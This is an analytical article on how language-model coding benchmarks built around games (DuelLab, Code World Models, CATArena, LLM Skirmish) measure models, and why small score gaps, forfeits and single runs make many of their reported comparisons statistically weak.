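Each entry's average on DuelLab covers only the games it has played, so two averages may cover different games. DuelLab's *Kimi K2.6 tops mixed play* compares Kimi K2.6, with 19 entries, to its predecessor K2.5, with 50, and warns that the comparison may shift as K2.6 gets more entries. Comparing the two models only on games both have played would remove one source of error.

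### How much one attempt varies

The standard deviations in these examples are invented. Several studies from 2026 did measure how much coding agents' results vary when researchers repeat the same test, though none of them used games.

The largest is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Results varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, partly because servers don't do the calculations exactly the same way each time. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

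These totals vary by only a few points because they average over 500 tasks. If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the total corresponds to about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points, on a single task. A score based on 18 tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points from run to run. A model's average over 18 game programs is closer to this case than to a 500-task total.

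Two smaller studies also found stable total scores but unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one setup five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, although 16 of 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two setups that differed only in the help the model received after a failed first attempt, so first-attempt results should have been the same. At temperature 0, they still differed on 113 of 980 tasks.

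Some models' scores vary more between runs than others'. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, which is 25 times the difference between the two models' grades. A single value of s_program would therefore be too high for some models and too low for others.

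The closest comparison for one program in one game is *Identical Runs, Different Results*, in which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and measured how often the resulting program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

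Even 20 attempts at a single task leave a lot of uncertainty. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compared agents on original and rewritten versions of the same code, with 20 runs of each. When an agent solved a task in all 40 runs, the confidence interval for the difference in success rate between the two versions still ran from −16 to +16 percentage points.

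### Can a few programs be enough?

DuelLab says its format can give a strong signal from a few programs because writing code that plays abstract games well is a demanding test of intelligence. This reason doesn't support the conclusion, since a demanding test can still be noisy. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* also cites earlier tests by DuelLab's makers but doesn't give the results.

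A Hacker News commenter takes the opposite view. The commenter is evidently from Gert Labs, since they present that benchmark's rankings as their own. They argue that a $30 run is very noisy on many tasks that software can check, and say Gert Labs usually spends at least ten times as much on a model in GLM-5.3's price class.

Both can be right, because the number of programs needed depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about 16 × s²/d² programs per model, where s is the standard deviation of one program's score. In the invented example, with every program written for a different game, s is about 32. Detecting a 40-point gap then takes about 10 programs per model, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 167. Detecting the 3.4-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would take more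 than 1,400.

Published estimates follow the same rule. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to confirm the differences they saw. They also cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. Evaluations commonly use far fewer runs. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, requires five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

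DuelLab's March table is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4, at 79.9, writes better game programs than Minimax M2.5, at 25.8. But DuelLab also interprets much smaller gaps in its posts. According to the post on Claude Opus 4.7, the model scored about 1 point more than its predecessor at the highest reasoning effort. By the time of the Kimi post, Opus 4.7's score at that setting had risen from 73.2 to 79.1, while GPT-5.4's had fallen from 83.0 to 80.8. The field and the games may have changed, but a reader can't treat a 1-point difference as an improvement when scores move by several points between posts.

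The V shape in the title describes Claude Opus 4.7's scores, which were 72.6 without extra reasoning, 63.0 at medium effort and 73.2 at the highest. DuelLab ranks each setting separately, so the dip could mean that the other models gained more from medium effort, even if Claude's own programs didn't get worse. The order of two models can also depend heavily on which programs they play against. Without extra reasoning, Kimi K2.5 was 7.9 points ahead of K2.6 in the separate ranking, but 12.9 points behind in the mixed one, where programs from all settings play each other.

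AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* handles small score gaps more cautiously. It has each model build the same web application and grades the result out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 94 on one run and 93 on another, and the blog groups all models scoring above 90 together. Two runs are too few to measure the spread, but grouping avoids a ranking that the data can't support.

The price of a sample helps explain why benchmarks collect so few. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, $30 buys 16 runs and $300 buys 163. With the invented standard deviations, 16 runs are enough to detect a gap of about 32 points, and 163 runs are enough to detect a gap of about 10. Prices vary widely: one run of the AkitaOnRails task cost about $3.55 to $16 for the leading models.

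Matches between finished programs don't call a language model, so they cost very little, and DuelLab can simulate millions of them in batches. Adding a new game is much more expensive because every model has to write programs for it. If 27 models write three programs each, the 81 programs cost about $150 at the average price above. Designing and testing the game takes additional work.

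## Code World Models: the same games played directly and through code

Benchmarks rarely use the same games for direct play and code play, so when a model does better in code play, the games may be the reason. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using the same games and the same model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten two-player games directly against an opponent that ran on code Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The researchers report that the code-based player did as well as or better than the direct player in nine of the ten games.

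In CodeClash and DuelLab, the model writes a program that plays the game. In Code World Models, it writes a *code world model*, a program that only simulates the game's rules, and a standard search algorithm uses the simulator to choose moves. The comparison with direct play therefore changes the computing power behind each move as well as the mode of play.

### From rules to a simulator

Gemini receives the text of the rules and the records of five example matches. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves in a position, return the position after a move, work out what each player can see, and calculate the payoffs at the end.

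Software turns every step of the example matches into a unit test. In tic-tac-toe, a test might supply a board with an X in the centre and the move "O in the top left corner", then compare the function's output with the board that followed in the match. When a test fails, Gemini gets the error message and revises the code. This is close to agentic coding, except that the harness runs the tests and selects which version Gemini should revise next. The harness stops when all tests pass or after 500 calls to the model.

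Connect Four needed two calls on average, while gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, used all 500 and still failed. On 10,000 new moves, the simulators were fully accurate in four of the five games without hidden information and 99.93% accurate in backgammon. In the games with hidden information, they were at least 98% accurate in four but only about 75% accurate in gin rummy.

### How the search picks a move

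*Monte Carlo tree search* estimates how good a move is by simulating many continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves the search has already tried until it reaches a new position. The search estimates the value of that position, usually by playing random moves to the end of the match, and updates the average result of every move along the way. To decide which move to follow, it picks the one with the highest value of

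average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is how many of them tried this move, and c is a constant, often about 1.4. Suppose N is 100. A move with an average of 0.6 after 60 tries gets 0.99, and a move with an average of 0.5 after 10 tries gets 1.46. The search tries the second move next because it knows less about it.

Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per move, normally with ten random continuations for each new position, for a total of up to 10,000 continuations per move. Random play is a crude way to judge a position, so Gemini also wrote *value functions*, which estimate a position's value directly. There are no correct answers to test these estimates against, so the researchers ran a tournament between several versions and kept the best one. Value functions helped only in generalized tic-tac-toe and Bargaining.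 In the other eight games, the code-based player used none of Gemini's ideas about good strategy.

Hidden information adds a difficulty, because the search needs a complete position and a card player can't see the opponent's hand. Gemini therefore wrote an *inference function*, which guesses a full history of the match, including the deal, consistent with what the player has seen. If the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and the player has the king, one simulation may give the opponent the queen and the next one the jack. The tests check that a guess is possible but not that it is likely. For example, an opponent who keeps raising probably has a good card, but a function that ignores this would still pass.

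### Ten games and many forfeits

The direct player had the same rules and example matches and could reason before each move, but it got no list of legal moves. An illegal move or a software exception lost the match at once. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a milder rule for chess. The model also gets no list, but it can retry an illegal move up to three times.

The table combines 100 matches with the code-based player going first and 100 with it going second. The last three rows give average payoffs, because those games don't simply end in a win or a loss.

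| Game | Result for the code-based player | Forfeits by Gemini | Forfeits by the code-based player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 200 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 wins | 3 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 wins, 1 draw, 17 losses | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized chess | 200 wins | 189 | 0 |
| Quadranto | 166 wins, 8 draws, 26 losses | 16 | 0 |
| Hand of War | 68 wins, 14 draws, 118 losses | 16 | 50 |
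| Bargaining | 8.9 against 4.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leduc poker | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gin rummy | +121.8 | 199 | 1 |

The first five games have no hidden information. Generalized tic-tac-toe is won with four in a row on a 6×6 board, and generalized chess has unfamiliar pieces on a 5×5 board. The researchers invented or adapted both, along with Quadranto and Hand of War, so that Gemini couldn't have seen their code in training.

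About half of the wins in the first five games came from forfeits, including every win in backgammon. Backgammon moves had to follow an elaborate notation, so formatting errors may have caused some of those forfeits.

In gin rummy, the worst simulator produced one of the most lopsided results. The published payoffs match a calculation in which a forfeit loses 123 points and every other match scores zero. Gemini forfeited 199 matches and the code-based player forfeited one, so the average is 123 × 198/200, or 121.8. The score therefore shows only which player forfeited first. Against a search that used the game's true code, the code-based player forfeited 94% of its matches.

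Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are much better evidence of stronger play, since almost no match in either game ended in a forfeit. The Connect Four result also holds for newer models. In a small rerun reported in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 nano, each played 30 matches against a search on its own simulator. The search won 29 and 30 of these matches, respectively, and the models playing directly made only two illegal moves in total.

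In Hand of War, the one game that Lehrach and colleagues count as a defeat, 50 of the code-based player's 118 losses were forfeits. When the inference function guessed only the current position instead of the whole history, the forfeits disappeared and the result was nearly even, with 85 wins and 89 losses. But the same change cut the wins in Quadranto from 166 to 95. A detail of the harness can therefore determine whether code play appears better than direct play.

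### Legal moves, correct code and search

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model gains just from avoiding illegal moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than 2.5 Pro, wrote a function that checks whether a move is legal. Flash still chose every move but had to choose again if the function rejected its choice. Over 16 two-player games with 40 matches each, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of matches against 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Flash without the checker. The method used no search, so a program that only blocks illegal moves can enable a smaller model to beat a larger one more often than it loses.

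When one illegal move loses the match, even a modest error rate leads to frequent losses. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that about 84% of Flash's chess moves are legal. If errors were independent, Flash would have only a 17% chance of making ten legal moves in a row.

To measure how much errors in Gemini's code weakened play, Lehrach and colleagues matched the code-based player against the same search using the game's true code. The code-based player won 97 matches and lost 103 in Connect Four, and in generalized chess it won 67, lost 60 and drew 73. In these two games, Gemini's code served the search as well as the true code did. In backgammon, the code-based player won 15 matches and lost 185. The researchers don't explain this result, and they describe the two players as similarly good in all five games without hidden information. The few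 moves that Gemini's code gets wrong in backgammon may be important ones.

In a further experiment, Lehrach and colleagues kept the simulators but replaced the search with a small neural network, which trained inside each simulator for ten million steps and chose moves without looking ahead. Against Gemini in Connect Four, the network won 94 of 200 matches, while the search had won all 200. In generalized tic-tac-toe, the network won 129, compared with 182 for the search. Much of the advantage in these games therefore came from the search rather than from having a correct simulator. The comparison probably overstates the search's contribution somewhat, because the network had trained only against an opponent that moved at random.

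The network's results also show that forfeits can hide weak play. When the network went second in generalized chess, Gemini forfeited only 5 of 100 matches but lost another 90 in normal play.

A simulator also makes looking ahead more reliable. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested newer models on Chinese chess and let them submit planned sequences of moves. Of the single-move plans, 96.3% were legal, but only 37.4% of the plans with five to eight moves were legal throughout. The longer plans also came from different positions, so the drop doesn't reflect planning ability alone. A correct simulator rules out illegal moves at any depth.

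### What a win is evidence of

A win by the code-based player shows that Gemini understood the rules well enough to write a usable simulator. It is weaker evidence of code quality, because the search plays equally well with any correct simulator. The share of simulators that pass their tests is more direct evidence. Aguilar Martín found that GPT-5.4 mini wrote a passing simulator of generalized chess in four of five attempts, while the smaller nano model failed all five.

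A win is also not good evidence of the model's decision-making, since an algorithm designed by people picks the moves. With 10 simulations per move instead of 1,000, the same code would probably win less often. Lehrach and colleagues also didn't test the direct player against a search that used the game's true code. If that search had won just as easily, it would have shown that the win required only a correct copy of the rules, not Gemini's code in particular.

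The gap between the two modes therefore doesn't measure the difference between coding skill and decision skill, which also matters for a score that mixes the modes, such as Gert Labs'. In DuelLab or CodeClash, the model has to write any search its program uses, so the search is partly the model's achievement. But a program could still win by taking more time to search. *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) controls for this by giving every program the same processor and at most one second per move in two-player games. A faster program can still examine more positions in that second, but that advantage comes from better code.

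Code can also beat direct play when the program isn't given a search algorithm. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs to play 16 one-player games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 playing directly with high reasoning effort. The lead is small, and GPT-5.2 did better in more of the games (five, compared with three for the programs). The researchers didn't test two-player games, where a good program often has to search through the opponent's replies.

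### The simulator that passed and still lost

In July 2026, Aguilar Martín showed that a simulator can pass every accuracy test and still lead the search to lose. The experiment used generalized chess with one added rule. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins instead of drawing.

The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 matches between random players, or about 2.5%. Players that search make fewer blunders and reach move 100 far more often. Aguilar Martín estimates that the rule decides about half of their matches. That seems too high, because only 28% to 43% of such matches reached move 100 in the paper's own measurements, but the true share is clearly much more than 2.5%.

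The accuracy tests come from matches between random players. If none of those matches ends under the extra rule, a simulator without the rule predicts every recorded move correctly. With r as the share of random matches in which the rule matters and N as the number of test matches, the chance of this is (1 − r)^N. The expected damage is

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

where the play cost is the drop in win rate when the simulator lacks the rule. With 40 test matches, the chance of missing the rule is 0.975^40, or about 36%. With five example matches, as in the original Code World Models study, it would be about 88%. Getting it below 1% would take about 180 matches.

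To measure the effect on play, Aguilar Martín had two players run the same search with the same number of simulations, one with the correct rules and the other with a hand-written simulator that lacked the extra rule. The second player scored 40.4% over 2,400 matches, counting draws as half a win. When both had the correct rules, the score was 49.5%. The faulty simulator was right in at least 98% of the positions the search visited, but its few errors affected who won.

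Simulators written by a language model had the same problem. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 simulators from rules that left out the extra one, and nine passed the tests. In all nine cases, the missing rule happened not to come up in the test matches. These simulators scored 34.5%, about 15 points below an even match. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed, and they scored about 2 points below an even match.

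More examples didn't fix the error. One simulator still lacked the rule after the model was given 54 moves that depended on it, taken from real matches. In another test, the error messages showed the expected result next to the wrong one, but none of 12 attempts recovered the rule. When the instructions stated the rule, the model coded it correctly the first time. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate rules into code but don't infer missing ones.

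This may not hold for every model, since the tests covered only OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Bargaining, one of the ten games in the original study, is a possible counterexample, because Gemini's simulators were 98% accurate on new moves even though the game's "rules" were general advice on haggling. However, the game's source code is public, so Gemini may have remembered it.

The tests count every recorded move equally, but one rare position can decide a match. A high pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee good play, and playing matches can expose errors that unit tests miss. The defeat isn't evidence of poor coding, though, because GPT-5.4 mini had implemented the rules it was given, and the missing rule was a fault in its instructions.

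The problem also doesn't affect every game. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a simulator on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. For larger games, it can help to add matches between strong players to the tests. In a small hidden-information game built to test this, a faulty inference function passed tests on 2,000 random matches, but the agent using it lost every match. Replacing one of those random matches with a match played by a strong player exposed the error.

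### LLM Skirmish and TetrisBench

LLM Skirmish (2026) is a benchmark motivated by the observation that leading models could write whole software projects in one attempt but struggled to get out of a cave when playing the video game Pokémon Red directly. Five models wrote JavaScript programs to play a real-time strategy game based on Screeps, which people also play by writing code. The models could revise their programs between the five rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85% of its matches, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 68%.

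The models never play this game directly, so the benchmark can't measure the contrast that inspired it. Pokémon Red and Screeps also differ in much more than how they are played. Even within code play, Gemini 3 Pro's results were uneven. In a simulation that pitted all the programs against each other, its first-round programs won about 70% of their matches, more than any other model's, but its later ones won only 15%. The benchmark's makers suspect that it read too many earlier results before revising.

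A less formal project, Li's *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris* (2026), did use one game for both modes. Li first asked models to choose each move from a description of the board, and their play was incoherent. Li then had them write a function that scores a position, and the results improved greatly. Li gives no scores for direct play, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The code version again had help from a search, but this one looked only one move ahead, trying every legal placement and choosing the one with the highest score.

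## CATArena: the first program and the later ones

In LLM Skirmish, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the strongest programs of the first round and much weaker ones after revising them. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) gives each entrant one score for its first program and another for how its programs change over later rounds. It reports only a weak correlation between the two scores and concludes that writing a good first program and improving it are distinct abilities.

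### Four rounds, two scores

The entrants are *agents*, each a model with its harness. Six of them share a minimal harness, which lets the model edit files, run commands and execute Python. A second tournament sets the best of these six against four commercial coding tools: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. All the models date from 2025.

In the first round, each agent receives the game's code and a sample player, and writes its own program. It can run the program and practise on a game server before submitting, so even the first program is the product of agentic coding. The programs then play each other. In each later round, the agent gets the previous round's rankings, move-by-move logs and source code for all the programs, and revises its own program. The main experiment has four rounds.

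Four of the six tasks are games: gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Texas Hold'em, bridge and chess. The other two are software tasks that score the code directly, without opponents. OIBench uses problems from programming olympiads, and in SWE-Perf the agent has to make existing software run faster.

*Basic performance*, S_base, is the average score of an agent's first program against the other agents' first programs. If W(i, j) is the share of the points that agent i takes from agent j, with a draw as half a win, then

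S_base(i) = average of W(i, j) over all opponents j

An average agent scores 0.5 in three of the games. In Hold'em, all six agents play at one table and only one wins, so the average is 0.17.

*Evolutionary capability*, S_evo, describes the trend. Let G1 to G4 be the strength of an agent's program in each round, measured as its average score against all the other programs from all four rounds, including the agent's own. Every program meets practically the same opponents, so a higher G means a better program. S_evo is the slope of the straight line that best fits the four values. For four rounds, the usual formula for a slope reduces to

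S_evo = 0.3 × (G4 − G1) + 0.1 × (G3 − G2)

Suppose an agent's programs score 0.30, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.55. The slope is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.07, so the agent gains about 7 percentage points per round, even though its score fell in round three.

### Who improved, and at what

The table gives S_base for the six agents with the minimal harness, followed by S_evo in brackets.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek 3.1 | Doubao-Seed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 Coder |
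|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 0.88 (+0.030) | 0.23 (+0.014) | 0.33 (−0.046) | 0.25 (+0.156) | 0.48 (+0.012) | 0.85 (−0.196) |
| Hold'em | 0.58 (+0.072) | 0.01 (+0.006) | 0.04 (−0.011) | 0.01 (+0.024) | 0.16 (+0.025) | 0.20 (+0.019) |
| Bridge | 0.79 (+0.062) | 0.00 (0.000) | 0.20 (+0.013) | 0.90 (−0.083) | 0.47 (−0.095) | 0.65 (+0.003) |
| Chess | 0.90 (−0.061) | 0.00 (0.000) | 0.58 (−0.214) | 0.58 (−0.158) | 0.38 (−0.044) | 0.58 (−0.187) |
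| OIBench | 0.32 (+0.040) | 0.10 (−0.029) | 0.41 (+0.041) | 0.40 (+0.022) | 0.41 (+0.031) | 0.10 (+0.099) |
| SWE-Perf | 0.02 (−0.0016) | 0.02 (−0.0011) | 0.00 (+0.0002) | 0.01 (+0.0012) | 0.02 (+0.0005) | 0.01 (+0.0036) |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the best first program in three of the four games, and it kept improving in every game but chess. No agent improved in chess. Five got worse, and DeepSeek stayed at zero because it relied on Stockfish, a ready-made chess engine that it failed to set up correctly and kept trying to use in later rounds.

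The declines are odd, since an agent could keep its old program, test the new one against it, and go back if the new one is worse, as a programmer would. Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents can't reliably judge their own work and often replace a sound strategy with a worse one. A harness that kept whichever version won would prevent many of these declines, so a negative slope partly reflects the lack of such a check.

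Fu and colleagues also conclude that commercial harnesses mainly improve the first program. OIBench is the best check on this because its scores don't depend on the opponents. On OIBench, all four commercial tools started higher than the same company's model in the minimal harness. Gemini CLI, for example, began at 0.63, against 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The slopes were steeper for Codex (+0.186) and Claude Code (+0.072) but shallower for the other two, so the harness can affect improvement too.

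The first version of the study also had each program play against the model that wrote it, with the model choosing its moves directly. Claude Sonnet 4's program won every point against Claude in gomoku and 88% in chess, but won none of its Hold'em tournaments. No agent's Hold'em program won more than half of its tournaments against its own model. There were only four matches in gomoku or chess and ten tournaments in Hold'em, but the results fit those of Code World Models, where code did best in games where looking ahead helps.

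### Learning from an opponent's code

To find out what the opponents' code contributes, Fu and colleagues ran the second round again without it, so that the agents could learn only from the logs of their own programs. These are the resulting strengths:

| Model | Gomoku, first program | Gomoku, own logs only | Gomoku, logs and code | OIBench, first program | OIBench, own logs only | OIBench, logs and code |
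|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.814 | 0.520 | 0.951 | 0.318 | 0.204 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.363 | 0.265 | 0.333 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.000 |
| Doubao-Seed | 0.716 | 0.039 | 0.598 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.225 | 0.794 | 0.118 | 0.403 | 0.346 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.413 | 0.470 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.618 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 0.398 |

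The second program beat the first in only 4 of 12 cases when agents had all the feedback, and also in 4 when they had only their own logs. Only Claude gained from other agents' code on both tasks. Qwen3 Coder quadrupled its score on OIBench. Fu and colleagues infer that most agents can't combine the two sources and treat other agents' code as a distraction.

The opponents' code may have confused the agents, but the scores vary too much to establish this. Gemini's second gomoku program scored 0.794 without the opponents' code and 0.118 with it, and GPT-5's scored 0.480 and 0.020. A single bug could cause differences this large. On OIBench, DeepSeek and Doubao-Seed scored zero after seeing the others' code, which looks more like a broken submission than a bad strategy. Generating several second programs for each condition would show whether the extra code confuses the agents or any large rewrite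 is risky. In CodeClash, too, access to the opponent's program had mixed effects.

Some agents copied their competitors. Fu and colleagues gave pairs of programs the same game positions and counted how often they chose the same move. In Hold'em, DeepSeek and Doubao-Seed dropped their own approach and played like a competitor. This helped them little, as DeepSeek gained 0.006 per round and Doubao-Seed lost 0.011. A copy of last round's winner may have to play against the winner's improved version and other copies.

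Claude used the same material better. It searched the tournament reports for the most successful players, studied how aggressively they bet, and replaced a simple formula with a strategy that takes the opponents into account. Many models in CodeClash, by contrast, barely read their logs. A Claude model, Sonnet 4, also came first at poker in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, for which Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write programs in five stages of refinement and averaged several trials. Their tournament ranks the refined programs, so it can't show how much of that lead existed before refinement.

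Fu and colleagues argue that sharing code narrows the gap between competitors in a game, while the software tasks widen it. The spread of scores shrank over the rounds in Hold'em and bridge (correlations with the round number of −0.81 and −0.82), but it hardly changed in gomoku (−0.05) and grew in chess (+0.55). With only four rounds, a correlation must exceed about 0.95 in magnitude to make chance an unlikely explanation, and none of these is that strong.

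### Changed rules

A model may know how to write a chess program because it has seen hundreds of them. Fu and colleagues therefore also ran variants of the games, such as Hold'em with some hand rankings swapped and Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. A memorized strategy can fail badly under the changed rules. Scores for the first programs varied more on these variants, because some agents didn't produce a valid program at all.

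The slopes still differed between agents, and Fu and colleagues take this as confirmation that S_evo measures an intrinsic ability, but chance alone could also produce such differences. If S_evo does measure an ability, the agents that improve most under the normal rules should also tend to improve most under the changed ones. Results from the first version of the study, which measured improvement as the average gain over the first program, allow a rough check. For the six agents with the minimal harness, the correlation between gains under normal and changed rules works out at 0.50 in gomoku, 0.24 in Hold'em and −0.06 in both bridge and chess. In normal chess, for example, GPT-5's score fell by 0.525, the largest drop of any agent, but it did not fall in the variant. Qwen3 Coder's score fell by 0.187 in normal chess and 0.532 in the variant.

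Improvement doesn't carry over between tasks either. Qwen3 Coder had the steepest decline in gomoku and the steepest rise on both software tasks, so it is hard to call it a good or a bad learner. The ability to improve may not be a single ability, and we would want to know whether it is before asking if it is independent of first-attempt skill.

### Are the two abilities independent?

Fu and colleagues describe the correlation between S_base and S_evo as weak across all tasks but give no figure. It can be calculated from their results for the six minimal agents:

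| Task | Correlation of S_base and S_evo |
|---|---|
| Gomoku | −0.55 |
| Hold'em | +0.89 |
| Bridge | −0.15 |
| Chess | −0.47 |
| OIBench | −0.03 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.44 |

Not all of these correlations are weak, and their signs differ. With six agents, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.8. Only the Hold'em correlation is outside that range, and it drops to 0.43 without Claude. The SWE-Perf correlation means very little because the published first scores are all 0.00, 0.01 or 0.02. In the commercial tournament, which had five agents, the correlations range from −0.59 to +0.17.

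Several features of the design also push the correlation down, regardless of the agents' actual abilities. Strong starters have little room to rise. An agent that goes from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00 in round two and stays there gets a slope of only 0.03, while one that goes from 0.25 to 0.60 in the same round and stays there gets 0.105, though it is still much weaker. An agent that starts at zero cannot fall. The best minimal agent's first gomoku program scored 0.00 in the commercial tournament, and the agent then had the steepest rise there, at +0.176.

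Luck matters as well, because the first program counts in both measures. Imagine that all the agents are equally good and learn nothing, so that each program's strength is a random draw. An agent with a lucky first program gets a high S_base, and its later programs will probably be worse, which gives it a falling line. If G1 stands in for S_base, the slope formula gives the correlation in this case:

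−0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) = −0.67

This is more negative than any of the six figures. The effect is weaker for real agents because they differ in skill, but it could still produce a measured correlation near zero when the true one is positive.

The rankings of the first programs depended a good deal on luck, especially in gomoku. The main results come from a single run of four rounds. Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times and found the rankings stable on the whole. The standard deviation of an agent's first-round rank, averaged across the six agents, was 0.64 places in chess and 1.33 in gomoku. Ranking six agents at random would give about 1.4. The gomoku scores of first programs are therefore poor predictors of how well the same agents would do on a second attempt.

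A positive slope can also reflect recovery from a bad round rather than progress. On OIBench, Doubao-Seed's score fell from 0.408 to zero in round two, yet its slope over the four rounds was +0.041. The fall accounts for all of that slope, because a low second-round score raises it. If the second program had scored the same as the first and the later scores hadn't changed, the slope would have been zero.

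So the data support the claim in the abstract of *CATArena* for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference that improvement is "not strictly correlated" with initial skill, but not the stronger claim that the two abilities are independent. Claude's decline in chess shows that a strong start doesn't guarantee progress. A better test would include many more agents and run each one several times, taking S_base from some runs and S_evo from the others so that a lucky first program couldn't affect both.

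More rounds would help less, because when Fu and colleagues extended gomoku and OIBench to seven rounds, most of the gains came in the first four and the ranking then stabilized.

### The pattern at Gert Labs

Gert Labs reports a similar contrast, in which Chinese models gain from using tools and Gemini models are strongest at the first response. CATArena's results only partly match this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro started well and declined in bridge and chess, but did the reverse in gomoku. Qwen3 Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, started poorly on OIBench and improved, but in gomoku it started near the top and fell.

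However, the two benchmarks separate first attempts from later improvement at different points. Gert Labs compares one-shot coding with agentic coding. In CATArena, the agent can run and test its first program, so S_base includes any gain from using tools in that round. S_evo measures how the agent then uses tournament results and its opponents' programs. A model could be excellent at fixing its own errors but learn nothing from a lost poker game, or the reverse. The two benchmarks also tested models from different generations.

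Changes over time are better evidence that models can have one skill without the other. According to gertlabs, Anthropic's models led in tool use early on, even when other models seemed much smarter, while OpenAI's started out with more correct first attempts and became better at exploring and iterating in 2026. Both companies' models were strong at both from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 onwards. If that is right, a company can improve one skill without the other, but the best recent models have both, so a correlation between the skills would depend largely on which models are in the sample.

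A model's first-attempt skill may depend on its settings. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) scored 90 agent runs that each built the same web-style application from one detailed specification. More reasoning effort made the first try more reliable, but extra tools did not.

Gert Labs counts both one-shot and agentic coding in its total, so the total doesn't show how a model's scores on the two differ. A model that scores 90 in one-shot coding and 50 in agentic coding has the same average as a model with the opposite scores. The first would be better for someone who wants a short script straight away, and the second for someone who leaves an agent to work through a test suite overnight. If the separate scores are percentiles, they don't show how much a model gains from tools either, because a percentile also depends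 on how much its competitors gain.

Averaging an agent's first and last scores hides how much it improved. Qwen3 Coder's OIBench score rose from 0.10 to 0.43 in four rounds. The average of those two scores is about 0.27, the same as for an agent that started at 0.27 and never improved. CATArena avoids this by reporting two numbers, but they can't sensibly be averaged, since S_base is a score and S_evo is the change in score per round. Most readers would find the program's strength in each round more useful.

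## ProxyWar and SWE-Duel: game results beside ordinary software tests

If game scores measure coding ability, models that win games should also do well on ordinary programming tests. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) ran unit tests on game-playing programs and then entered the same programs in tournaments, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. In SWE-Duel, from October 2026, coding agents compete by planting bugs in real software for each other to find, rather than by playing games.

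### From prompt to tournament

In ProxyWar, a model receives the rules of a game and the form its program must take. The program gets the current position and a list of legal moves, and returns one of them. ProxyWar then tests the program in four layers, which check the structure of the code, basic behaviour such as returning a legal move, game situations such as an all-in bet in poker, and the response to unusual input. If a test fails, the model gets the error messages and can revise the program up to three times. Programs that pass enter the tournament. This is a limited form of agentic coding, because ProxyWar runs the tests and the model only reacts to the results.

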